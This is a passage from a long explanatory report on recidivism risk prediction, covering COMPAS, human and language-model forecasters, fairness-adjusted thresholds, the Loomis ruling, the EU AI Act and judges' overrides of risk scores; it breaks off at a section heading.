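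Lin and colleagues tested whether more information improved predictions about two other groups of people, whom agencies had scored with a revised version of the Level of Service Inventory. Some workers saw only each person's age, sex and prior arrests, while others saw age, sex and descriptions of ten risk factors, including criminal history, employment and drug use. The extra information barely helped the workers but improved the regression's ranking of people by risk.

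The difference matters for an agency that can supervise only half its caseload. Among 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison or jail, the half that the better-informed workers ranked as riskiest contained 58% of the recidivists, compared with 50% for a half picked at random. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the Level of Service Inventory and 80% when ranked by the regression. In the other group, 311 people under correctional supervision, the figures were 57% for the workers, 62% for the inventory and 66% for the regression.

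Dressel and Farid's result holds when the outcome is fairly common and people see only a few highly relevant facts, but not when the outcome is rare or people see more information. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, calls the workers' good performance "likely an artefact of study design". That is too strong for general recidivism in Broward, where workers did nearly as well without the feedback. The experiment did not test Holsinger and colleagues' claim that irrelevant details mislead people, because all ten of the added risk factors were relevant.

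### A complete model in four lines

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) presents CORELS, a program that searches for the best list of if-then rules short enough to print in full. CORELS rates each list by the share of people it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for every rule, so an extra rule improves the rating only if it prevents enough mistakes to outweigh the penalty. To avoid checking every possible list, the program abandons an opening sequence of rules once it can prove that no continuation would beat the best list found so far. The search ends with a proof that no other list built from the same traits would score better on the training data.

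Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give a list that CORELS produced for recidivism. In plain words, it is:

1. If the person is a man aged 19 or 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
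4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the rule list works. Luis has no record, but he is 20, so the first rule predicts an arrest. Karen is 40 and has three prior offences. None of the first three rules applies to her, so the list predicts no arrest. If Karen had one more prior offence, the list would predict an arrest, and if Luis were 21, it would predict none.

This model's flaws are easy to see. It rates a 20-year-old man with a clean record as a higher risk than a 40-year-old with three offences, yet it does not flag an 18-year-old man with a clean record. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using it. They argue that a defendant could challenge it, which is much harder with a secret formula.

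They give no accuracy figure for this list, but they say that even the most complicated machine-learning models seem to predict recidivism no better than very simple rules, and that COMPAS is about as accurate as models with far fewer inputs. If so, the list should predict correctly for roughly two in three defendants, as COMPAS does.

### Reconstructing the COMPAS formula

Rudin and colleagues had also tried to work out Northpointe's formula from the Broward data, starting with age. Suppose a raw score adds an amount for age to amounts for criminal record, education and drug problems, and these other amounts never lower the score. At every age, some people will have nothing else to add, so the lowest score at that age shows the contribution of age alone.

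With invented numbers, the lowest scores might be −1.0 at age 20, −1.6 at 30, −2.0 at 40 and −2.2 at 50. If the formula simply multiplied age by a weight, the lowest score would fall by the same amount each decade. Here it falls by less each time. Rudin and colleagues found a bend of this kind in the real scores, although Northpointe's guide describes a straight-line formula. For the violence score, for example, the guide gives:

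score = −w × age − w × age at first arrest + w × history of violence + w × vocation and education + w × history of noncompliance

where w stands for a weight. They then subtracted the estimated contribution of age from each score and looked at what remained. They could not fully recover the part that depends on criminal history, but they found no clear sign that the remainder depended on race.

"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" concluded that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The regression made no such assumption, since it sorted people into three age bands. But the bands were wide, and the middle one treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. If Black defendants tended to be younger within a band, some of the effect of age would have shown up as an effect of race. The criticism therefore weakens the "45 percent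 more likely" figure but does not affect the false positive rates, which don't depend on a regression.

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the guide's description was "clearly informal" and that a practitioners' guide was not the right place to discuss how the program transformed its variables. They also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reconstruction used charges, and that every agency using the tool could see its variables and logic.

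Rudin and colleagues answered that the "informal" description was an equation, and that practitioners and reporters could easily take it literally, as they had. When they repeated their analysis with arrests, the pattern for criminal history became somewhat clearer. They also noted that an agency's access does not help the defendant, who cannot check the calculation. Northpointe seems to have conceded in its reply that age may enter the formula non-linearly, but the exact formula remained unknown. Rudin and colleagues welcomed signs that the company was trying to publish its model under a patent.

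### Language models as forecasters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can attempt the same task without special training. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo the 1,000 descriptions and the question that Dressel and Farid had used.

On average, the models' accuracy was less than two percentage points below that of COMPAS and no better than that of the pooled workers. The models predicted too many arrests in every racial group, with the largest excess over the actual rate among Hispanic defendants. Their answers agreed with the workers' majority vote for 83% to 87% of defendants, but with COMPAS for only 60% to 67%. This may be because the models and the workers had the same few facts, while COMPAS had others.

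Adding a photograph also changed the models' predictions, even when the image was a blank placeholder. Telling the models to ignore race, sex and age made Llama predict far fewer arrests and usually lowered its accuracy, while GPT-4o's accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. Refusals to answer were more common for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones.

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* compares GPT-4o-mini with four ordinary machine-learning models trained on Broward data. Without any examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini was right 64.3% of the time, compared with an average of 64.6% for the trained models. Adding 16 cases with known outcomes to the prompt lowered its average accuracy to 59.0%.

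The reported gap in false positive rates between racial groups is much larger for GPT-4o-mini, at 77.8 points compared with 23.6. This figure is hard to believe. Together with the paper's other results, it implies that the model wrongly flagged at least 78% of the non-recidivists in one group and missed at least 47% of the recidivists in the other. To reach 64% accuracy overall, it would have had to classify almost everyone else correctly, and no method comes close to that on these data. The paper also doesn't report which group had the higher rate.

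Two other papers found language models of little use for this kind of forecast. In *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), models that had not been trained to follow instructions gave the same answer for every COMPAS case, which made error rates equal across groups but the predictions useless. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to predict recidivism in a different set of defendants. The model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded traits explained. Its short explanations mostly cited past arrests and convictions, which did not predict recidivism in that sample.

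All of the named models are far weaker than the best available in late 2026. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* also tested GPT-5 and three other stronger models, but only on income data. A newer model might do better on the Broward file, but a good result would be hard to interpret because the file has been public since 2016 and the outcomes may have been in the model's training data.

### Why so many methods stop short of 70%

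These are the results for general recidivism in Broward:

| Forecaster | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicting no arrest for anyone | 52% |
| Average worker, with or without feedback | 62–64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Majority vote of 20 workers | 67% |
| Lin and colleagues' regression | 68% |

(The result for GPT-4o-mini comes from a different selection of defendants.)

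Dressel told Pacific Standard that neither the algorithms nor the workers could "break 65 percent", though the majority vote in her own study reached 67 percent. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) reports one interpretation of this ceiling, that the data contain no further signal. Because such different methods reached similar accuracy, the limit probably lies more in the data than in the methods.

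Accuracy can be limited even when people's risks differ widely. Suppose defendants fall into four equal groups whose chances of rearrest are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A forecaster who knew each person's chance would predict no rearrest for the first two groups and rearrest for the other two. These predictions would be right 80%, 60%, 60% and 80% of the time, or 70% overall. A forecaster could do better only with information that distinguishes people within the same group.

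Errors in the recorded outcomes further lower the highest accuracy that forecasters can appear to reach. If one record in ten is wrong at random, a forecaster who correctly predicts the actual behaviour of 75% of people will appear to be correct for only 70%. Arrest records miss many offences, so some apparent mistakes may be correct forecasts about people who reoffended but were never caught.

Better information might make predictions more accurate, but the evidence is mixed. COMPAS also uses education, work and drug problems, but it predicted no better than a formula with only age and prior convictions. In Lin and colleagues' other two groups, using ten risk factors improved how well the regression ranked people by risk but hardly changed the accuracy of its yes-or-no predictions. None of the studies had much information about people's lives after release, such as whether they found work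 or housing.

Dressel told Yale Scientific that accuracy below 70% is "really low" given what is at stake. COMPAS and the workers' majority vote had similar overall accuracy but agreed on only 69.2% of defendants. Their accuracies imply that both were right on 51% of defendants and both wrong on 18%. For the remaining 31%, the prediction depended on which of the two a court consulted.

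## Predictors altered to equalise error rates

More accurate prediction could narrow the racial gap in error rates, but the Broward experiments suggest that little more accuracy is available. An agency that wants more equal error rates therefore has to change how it makes or uses its predictions, and it can do so at three points:

- **The data.** Before training, the agency can reweight or resample past cases, for example by giving more weight to Black defendants who did not recidivate.
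- **The training.** It can add a penalty for unequal treatment, or train the predictor against a second program that tries to guess race from its output.
- **The thresholds.** It can leave the predictor alone and change the score at which a person counts as higher risk.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* points out that the first two require access to the training process, which users of a vendor's product often lack. Broward could not retrain COMPAS, but it could have set its own thresholds.

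### Different thresholds and coin flips

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to choose thresholds that equalise error rates. Their method needs a sample of past cases with known outcomes to set the thresholds. After that, it uses only each person's score and group. Suppose a score performs like this in two groups:

| Flag scores of at least | A, false positive rate | A, recidivists flagged | B, false positive rate | B, recidivists flagged |
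|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 5 | 45% | 75% | 20% | 55% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 35% | 70% |

With a threshold of 5 for everyone, the false positive rate is 45% in group A and 20% in group B. Raising A's threshold to 8 lowers its rate to 20%, the same as B's. But the score then flags 50% of A's recidivists and 55% of B's, so the false negative rates still differ.

No pair of thresholds in the table equalises both error rates, but the agency can equalise them by flagging some people in group B at random. In that group, it flags everyone who scores 8 or more, nobody who scores below 3, and a random half of those in between. B's error rates are then halfway between those in the top and bottom rows of the table, at 20% and 50%, the same as A's.

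The coin flip misses 5 more of every 100 recidivists in B, without preventing any wrong flags or helping anyone in A. In general, equalising both error rates means predicting no better for any group than for the group the score predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues think this gives the decision-maker an incentive to improve predictions for that group. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, is more wary and identifies cases in which a fairness constraint makes some subgroups significantly worse off.

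Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which equalises error rates only among people with the better outcome. For COMPAS, the better outcome is not recidivating, so equal opportunity means equal false positive rates. One threshold per group is enough to achieve this if the score is fine-grained.

In Broward, this would mean flagging white defendants who score 5 or more and Black defendants who score about 7 or more. In the sample that Flores and colleagues used, 42% of Black non-recidivists scored 5 or more and 14% scored 8 or more. If the 28% who scored 5 to 7 were spread evenly over those scores, a threshold of 7 would flag 23% of Black non-recidivists, close to the 22% of white non-recidivists flagged at a threshold of 5.

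Equalising both error rates is harder, especially for a court that sees only whether COMPAS flagged someone. With ProPublica's counts, the court would have to cancel 15% of Black defendants' flags at random. It would also have to flag 19% of the low-rated white defendants at random, about 310 people, although 71% of the low-rated white defendants did not recidivate. Both error rates would then be 38% in each group, and overall accuracy would fall from 65% to 62%. Using the full ten-point score should do less damage.

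Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They calculated a lender's profit as a share of the maximum possible:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates of both kinds | 80.2% |
| Equal share of each race approved | 69.8% |

The lender bears these costs and can reduce them by predicting better. A court has less incentive to improve its predictions, because poor ones mainly harm victims of crime and people detained in place of someone riskier.

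Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds only when better data are not an option, and they do not regard equal error rates as proof of fairness. They also proved that if a score is nearly optimal, adjusting its thresholds gives a predictor that is nearly optimal among those with equal error rates, so retraining would improve it little.

### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, argue that the threshold for detention should not differ by race if the aim is to prevent as much violent crime as possible with a given number of detentions. Let p be a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and let c be the number of violent crimes one detention must prevent, on average, to be justified. Detaining that defendant has an average net benefit of p − c, so the best rule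 is to detain everyone whose p is above c, regardless of race.

The same reasoning applies if the number of jail places is fixed. Suppose a county detains Black defendants with a risk above 35% and white defendants with a risk above 25%. It will detain a white defendant with a 26% risk and release a Black defendant with a 34% risk. Swapping the two prevents an average of 0.08 violent crimes without using another jail place. Further swaps prevent more crime until the thresholds are equal.

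Corbett-Davies and colleagues also proved that if the county must equalise false positive rates across groups, the best rule still uses a threshold within each group, but the thresholds generally differ.

"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates what is lost when detention rules must meet a fairness requirement. It uses data on 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County and a new model trained to predict a violent arrest within two years. The model did not use race, and its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the COMPAS violence score. The paper compares a hypothetical rule that detains the riskiest 30% of defendants with rules that also meet a fairness requirement. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

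| Requirement | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of each race detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal share detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Detaining 30% of the whole sample would put about 1,013 people in jail. Equalising false positive rates would jail about 142 low-risk people, meaning those the single-threshold rule would release, and would also release the same number of riskier people.

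The estimates are rough. They count violent arrests over two years, but pretrial detention usually ends sooner and would prevent only some of these crimes. The sample size also matches the number of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's violence regression, so the sample probably comes from the file that wrongly omits people whose only new offence was non-violent.

The argument for a single threshold also depends on how much harm detention does. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that all violent crimes are equally harmful to one another, and that the same is true of all detentions, though they say that relaxing these assumptions would not change the formal results much. They acknowledge that detaining a parent who is the sole carer of her children arguably does more harm. If detention did more harm to Black defendants on average, taking this into account could justify a higher average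 threshold for them. The calculation also leaves out long-term effects.

A further assumption is that the model measures true risk. If arrest records understate one group's offending, a single threshold for predicted arrests treats equally dangerous people differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that this problem is smaller for serious crimes than for minor ones. The arrest rates from 16 states described earlier suggest that it may still matter for violent crime, and that the records could understate either group's offending.

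### Why a single threshold gives unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues' rule applied the same risk threshold to all defendants. It detained 32% of the Black defendants who had no new violent arrest and 14% of the white ones, because more Black defendants had a predicted risk above the threshold.

Such a gap can arise even if two groups have the same base rate. Suppose a county flags everyone with a risk above 40%:

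| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People below the threshold | 500 with a 10% risk | 800 with a 25% risk |
| People above the threshold | 500 with a 50% risk | 200 with a 50% risk |
| Recidivists | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Non-recidivists flagged | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

A flag is correct half the time in both groups, and the county holds everyone to the same standard. The false positive rate is still two and a half times as high in A, because A has more people above the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, but a false positive rate also depends on how many people are well above or below the threshold.

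The gap ProPublica found is therefore not evidence that COMPAS flagged Black defendants at a lower risk threshold. But a single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with an example. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and a county detains everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Its score uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores them for white defendants and gives them all 20%, so the county detains only Black defendants.

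The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the county detains only Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately designed a score this way, but they warn that carelessness could have a similar effect. Detecting the problem requires inspecting how the score works, which outsiders could not fully do because of Northpointe's secrecy.

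### Is the cost overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the idea that making predictions fairer leads to more crime. They argue that rearrest is a racially biased measure of reoffending, so a model that predicts rearrest less accurately may predict reoffending just as well. They support this with a causal analysis of COMPAS scores and a test of models adjusted for fairness.

The causal analysis uses three methods to compare Black defendants with other defendants who have similar recorded traits. The first reweights the groups to balance their traits. If Black defendants are younger on average, for example, each young Black defendant counts for less. The second matches similar individuals and discards the rest. The third, a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort people into similar sets and compares scores within each set. The estimates range from 12% to 19%, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai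 interpret them as how much race raises a Black defendant's risk score.

These estimates do not support the conclusion about cost, because they concern COMPAS scores, not arrests. They are also weak evidence that race itself raises the scores. The article states that the analysis controls for criminal history, but its list of variables includes no measure of it. Prior arrests feed directly into COMPAS, so a difference in criminal records could produce the same estimates. ProPublica's regression is better evidence on this point because it adjusted for prior offences.

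Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models like COMPAS amplify bias. In their data, Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score. When they trained a logistic regression to predict who had a high score, the ratio in its predictions was 2.66. But yes-or-no predictions tend to exaggerate differences between groups. If 60% of one group and 40% of another had high scores, a model given only each person's group would predict a high score for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. The test shows how such a model behaves, but it doesn't establish whether COMPAS amplified bias in its own data.

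The test of fairness-adjusted models, which used 1,244 people from the corrected two-year file, is more informative. The table below shows results recalculated from the published counts. The two adjusted models come from separate searches, and each has its own unadjusted model for comparison.

| Model | False positive rate, Black | Others | False negative rate, Black | Others | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
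| Unadjusted, first search | 17.5% | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| Equal share flagged | 0.6% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| Unadjusted, second search | 26.7% | 10.1% | 23.7% | 49.7% | 76.5% |
| Equal error rates | 7.5% | 2.7% | 50.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The model designed to flag an equal share of each group does so by rating 98% of people low risk. Its accuracy is barely above the 64.5% that an agency would get by flagging no one, so it is poor evidence that a predictor can be made fair without losing accuracy.

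The model designed to equalise error rates does better, narrowing the gap in false positive rates from 17 points to 5 while lowering accuracy by only 0.6 points. But accuracy gives equal weight to wrong flags, which fall from 141 to 39, and missed recidivists, which rise from 151 to 261. A 21-point gap in false negative rates also remains, probably because the model learned to equalise errors in predicting COMPAS scores rather than rearrests.

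(All these accuracy figures need checking, since COMPAS itself is right for only about 65% of the Black and white defendants in the corrected file.)

Bias in arrest records does not make the extra missed recidivists harmless. Police had rearrested all 261 people the adjusted model missed. If other offenders escaped arrest, that would be a reason to flag more of them, but it would not make these 261 people safe. The errors would matter less if the arrests were mistaken or for minor offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that a court cares more about violence than about drug possession, but the increases of 4% to 9% that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated already concern arrests for violence.

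Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make a better argument, which needs no assumption about arrests. They cite research on model multiplicity, the finding that a prediction problem usually has many models with about the same accuracy, some of which produce smaller disparities. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' reasoning also implies that a small adjustment would add little violent crime. The first swaps away from a single threshold might detain someone with a 29% risk instead of someone with a 31% risk, each adding an expected 0.02 violent crimes. Each further swap adds more as the thresholds move apart, so halving a racial gap should add much less than half as many violent crimes as closing it.

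### Comparisons of methods and their stability

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies threshold adjustment to several models in eight evaluations, including one on COMPAS. The main measure is the difference between groups in the share of people predicted positive. The adjustment reduced this gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5.

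Five of the cases with large gaps were failures, but each became a success when the author either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds on separate data. For COMPAS, large gaps remained after the author excluded the small groups.

No method in these comparisons improves every measure. Elzayn and Goldin found on the Broward data that reducing one kind of unfairness tends to increase another. When they increased a penalty on the gap between groups in recidivists' average scores, the gap shrank but calibration across groups worsened.

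In the eight evaluations, the threshold program at first gave different results when the author ran the same code twice on the same data, because it made some decisions at random. Fixing the random seed made the results repeatable, but a defendant whose score falls in the range where the program randomises would still get a rating that depends on chance.

A 2019 comparison by Friedler and colleagues found that fairness methods were also sensitive to how the data was divided into training and test sets. Sampling error alone can cause much of this sensitivity. In the 1,244-person test set, the unadjusted model's 17-point gap in false positive rates has a margin of error of about 5 points. A method that beats another by 2 or 3 points on a single split of the COMPAS data could easily do worse than it on another split.

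## Risk scores in court: legal limits and effects on decisions

Equalising error rates changes the ratings courts receive, but it doesn't determine what courts do with them. The law restricts how judges may use a score, and their decisions often go against the score.

The leading American ruling on COMPAS is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), issued two months after ProPublica's article.

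### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences and alleged that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high risk for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The report also included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether a person should go to prison.

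The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences came to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible total of seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, in part because he could not check the score's accuracy when Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret. The court answered that he could still check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute any of them.

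That answer covers only some of the possible errors. A defendant who finds 12 arrests listed instead of 11 can ask for a correction, but can't tell how much one arrest affects the score or whether the comparison group suits Wisconsin. Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, had testified that the sentencing court did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS describes groups and that he had a right to an individual sentence. The court agreed that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person. It quoted the state corrections department's example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision, who gets a medium or high violence score despite never having committed a violent offence. But the court found no violation, because the judge had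 weighed the score alongside other facts.

His remaining argument was that COMPAS considered his sex. The court replied that a tool that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, so considering sex makes the scores more accurate. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The State said the program assessed men and women the same way, then ranked each person against a norm group of the same sex.

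If the State was right that COMPAS uses separate norm groups for men and women, the court's reasoning fits the method poorly, because those groups may be one reason COMPAS overstated women's risk relative to men's in Broward. They may also have lowered Loomis's own scores, if men's raw scores tend to be higher. The court also noted that Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim. Under the US Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, a generalisation about men and women can be unlawful even if it is statistically accurate.

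### Permission with warnings

The court held that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing, within limits. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must include these limits and the following warnings:

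- The company has used trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The scores compare defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated them for Wisconsin, and users must keep monitoring and re-norming them.
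- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply. The court allowed judges to use a low score to divert someone from prison, but not to use a score to decide whether someone goes there. These are often the same decision, because a judge who diverts defendants with low scores can end up sending others to prison because their scores are higher.

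The legal limits are also hard to enforce, because a judge who gave the score a lot of weight could write the same explanation as one who ignored it. The sentencing judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this.

Judges have no way to act on the warning about race, because it includes no figures and does not distinguish error rates from predictive values. A judge who responded by discounting high scores for Black defendants would estimate rearrest less accurately, because in Broward, Black defendants were rearrested at least as often as white defendants with the same score.

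Two justices who agreed with the result wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had still refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, which she called a mistake.

### Later rulings and American discrimination law

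The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so there is still no national ruling on COMPAS at sentencing. Other state courts have done little to settle the question. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see the full results, not just a summary, of the Level of Service Inventory, a risk assessment that had affected his probation. In two 2018 cases, *Guise* and *Gordon*, the Iowa Supreme Court left the due process question undecided because the defendants had not raised it at trial.

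None of these cases settled whether a court could use different thresholds for Black and white defendants, but it almost certainly could not. The separate thresholds that would equalise false positive rates in Broward would openly classify defendants by race. American courts apply strict scrutiny when the government treats people differently by race, so it must show a compelling reason and use racial classification no more than necessary. Roggensack also noted in *Loomis* that defendants have a due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of race.

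A racial gap in error rates does not by itself make a score unconstitutional. Since *Washington v. Davis* (1976), anyone challenging a racially neutral rule under the Equal Protection Clause has had to prove that officials intended to discriminate. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court applied this requirement to criminal sentencing and upheld a death sentence despite statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentencing.

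Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by agencies that receive federal money, and regulations under it have also covered policies with unjustified unequal effects, known as disparate impact. Private individuals have not been able to sue under those regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and the Justice Department removed the disparate impact provisions from its own regulations in December 2025. State law can go further, as in California, where the Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistical evidence of racial disparities to challenge charges and sentences.

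### The European Union's rules

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. The law firm Wiggin says it prohibits assessing a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on personality traits. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. Wiggin gives the example of a police force that predicts crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

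The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. A recidivism score that a judge considered alongside a proven offence would therefore probably be legal, but it would count as high-risk and have to meet requirements that include human oversight.

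The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. These are the dates in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in the Future of Privacy Forum's account:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality |
| 2 August 2025 | Enforcement of the ban |
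| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in areas such as policing and justice |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, regulators had not announced any action under the EU AI Act's bans as of early 2026. The standards for high-risk systems remain incomplete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

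Agencies can already face consequences under other laws. The Dutch probation service used a recidivism tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. An investigation found that the tool misjudged risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and could discriminate. The justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

The 2026 amendments also make it easier to check for unequal errors. An agency needs data on ethnicity to compare error rates by ethnicity, but European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The original Act let the makers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The amendments extend this permission to the agencies that use the systems. The Act does not specify whether agencies should compare false positive rates, predictive values or another measure.

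### Broward's judges before and after COMPAS

To find out whether risk scores affect judges' decisions, researchers have compared decisions made with and without them. In *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues collected more than 10,000 court records from Broward County, from before and after it began using COMPAS. They studied whether a sentence included confinement. To decide which factors to adjust for, they drew a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of which factors are assumed to affect which others.

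Defendants whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable defendants before COMPAS, and those rated high risk were much more likely to be confined. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the racial gap widened because Black defendants more often had high scores. As a hypothetical example, if confinement fell from 40% to 36% for Black defendants and from 30% to 22% for white defendants, the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 14.

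This is the most direct evidence on COMPAS in Broward, but it does not show that the scores caused the changes. The county used COMPAS for pretrial release, not at sentencing. The scores could still have affected sentencing indirectly, for instance if defendants detained before trial later received harsher sentences. But Judge Hurley, who ran most release hearings, had said he did not rely on the scores.

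Confinement could also seem to rise for high scorers and fall for low scorers if judges ignored COMPAS. Suppose 100 defendants look alike in the court records, but 40 have drug problems that the records don't show. Judges have always confined 50% of those 40 and 10% of the other 60, or 26% overall. COMPAS then rates the 40 high risk and the 60 low risk, and judges keep making the same decisions as before. Compared with the earlier overall rate of 26%, the confinement rate now seems to have risen to 50% for high scorers and fallen to 10% for low scorers.

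The overall fall in confinement could also have other causes, such as changes in policing or sentencing policy. Simple before-and-after comparisons can show either a rise or a fall. Stanford Rewired's *Encoded Bias* reports that after Fresno County, California, adopted a different tool, its pretrial jail population rose from 1,600 to about 2,000 in two years.

### Overrides in Virginia and Kentucky

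Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's summary, judges changed their sentencing at first but relied on the tool less over time.

According to *Man and machine*, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the tool's recommendations. Age, marital status and employment were linked to more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, but Black defendants received longer ones. The longer sentences could reflect racial bias, or facts about the cases that the researchers could not observe.

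Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Fewer people would have gone to prison, recidivism would have risen slightly, and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to older defendants. To estimate recidivism, they assumed that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned people who were riskier than others with the same score, the rise in recidivism would have been larger than estimated.

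The result for young defendants shows one reason judges override scores. Youth raises the predicted risk of rearrest, but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency. Age also has a large effect on COMPAS scores, so they would create the same conflict.

In Kentucky, a 2011 law, House Bill 463, required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote another study by Stevenson, which found that before the law, rural defendants were about eight percentage points more likely to be detained before trial than urban and suburban ones. After the law, this gap closed and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more strongly.

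Such regional differences can affect racial gaps even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Kentucky's rural counties are mostly white, so a fall in detention there mainly benefits white defendants. Individual decisions may also have differed by race. Stanford Rewired reports that judges' discretion soon cancelled out an initial rise in releases. It cites a 2019 study in which judges used that discretion to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

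Risk assessment tools often give judges a recommendation as well as a prediction. A prediction estimates how likely a person is to be rearrested, while a recommendation also reflects someone's view of how much risk is acceptable. The economist Alex Albright studied Kentucky bail cases and found that lenient recommendations made judges more lenient, apart from any effect of the predictions. An agency could therefore change who stays in jail by changing the recommendation attached to each score, without altering the formula.

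### How overrides change the error rates
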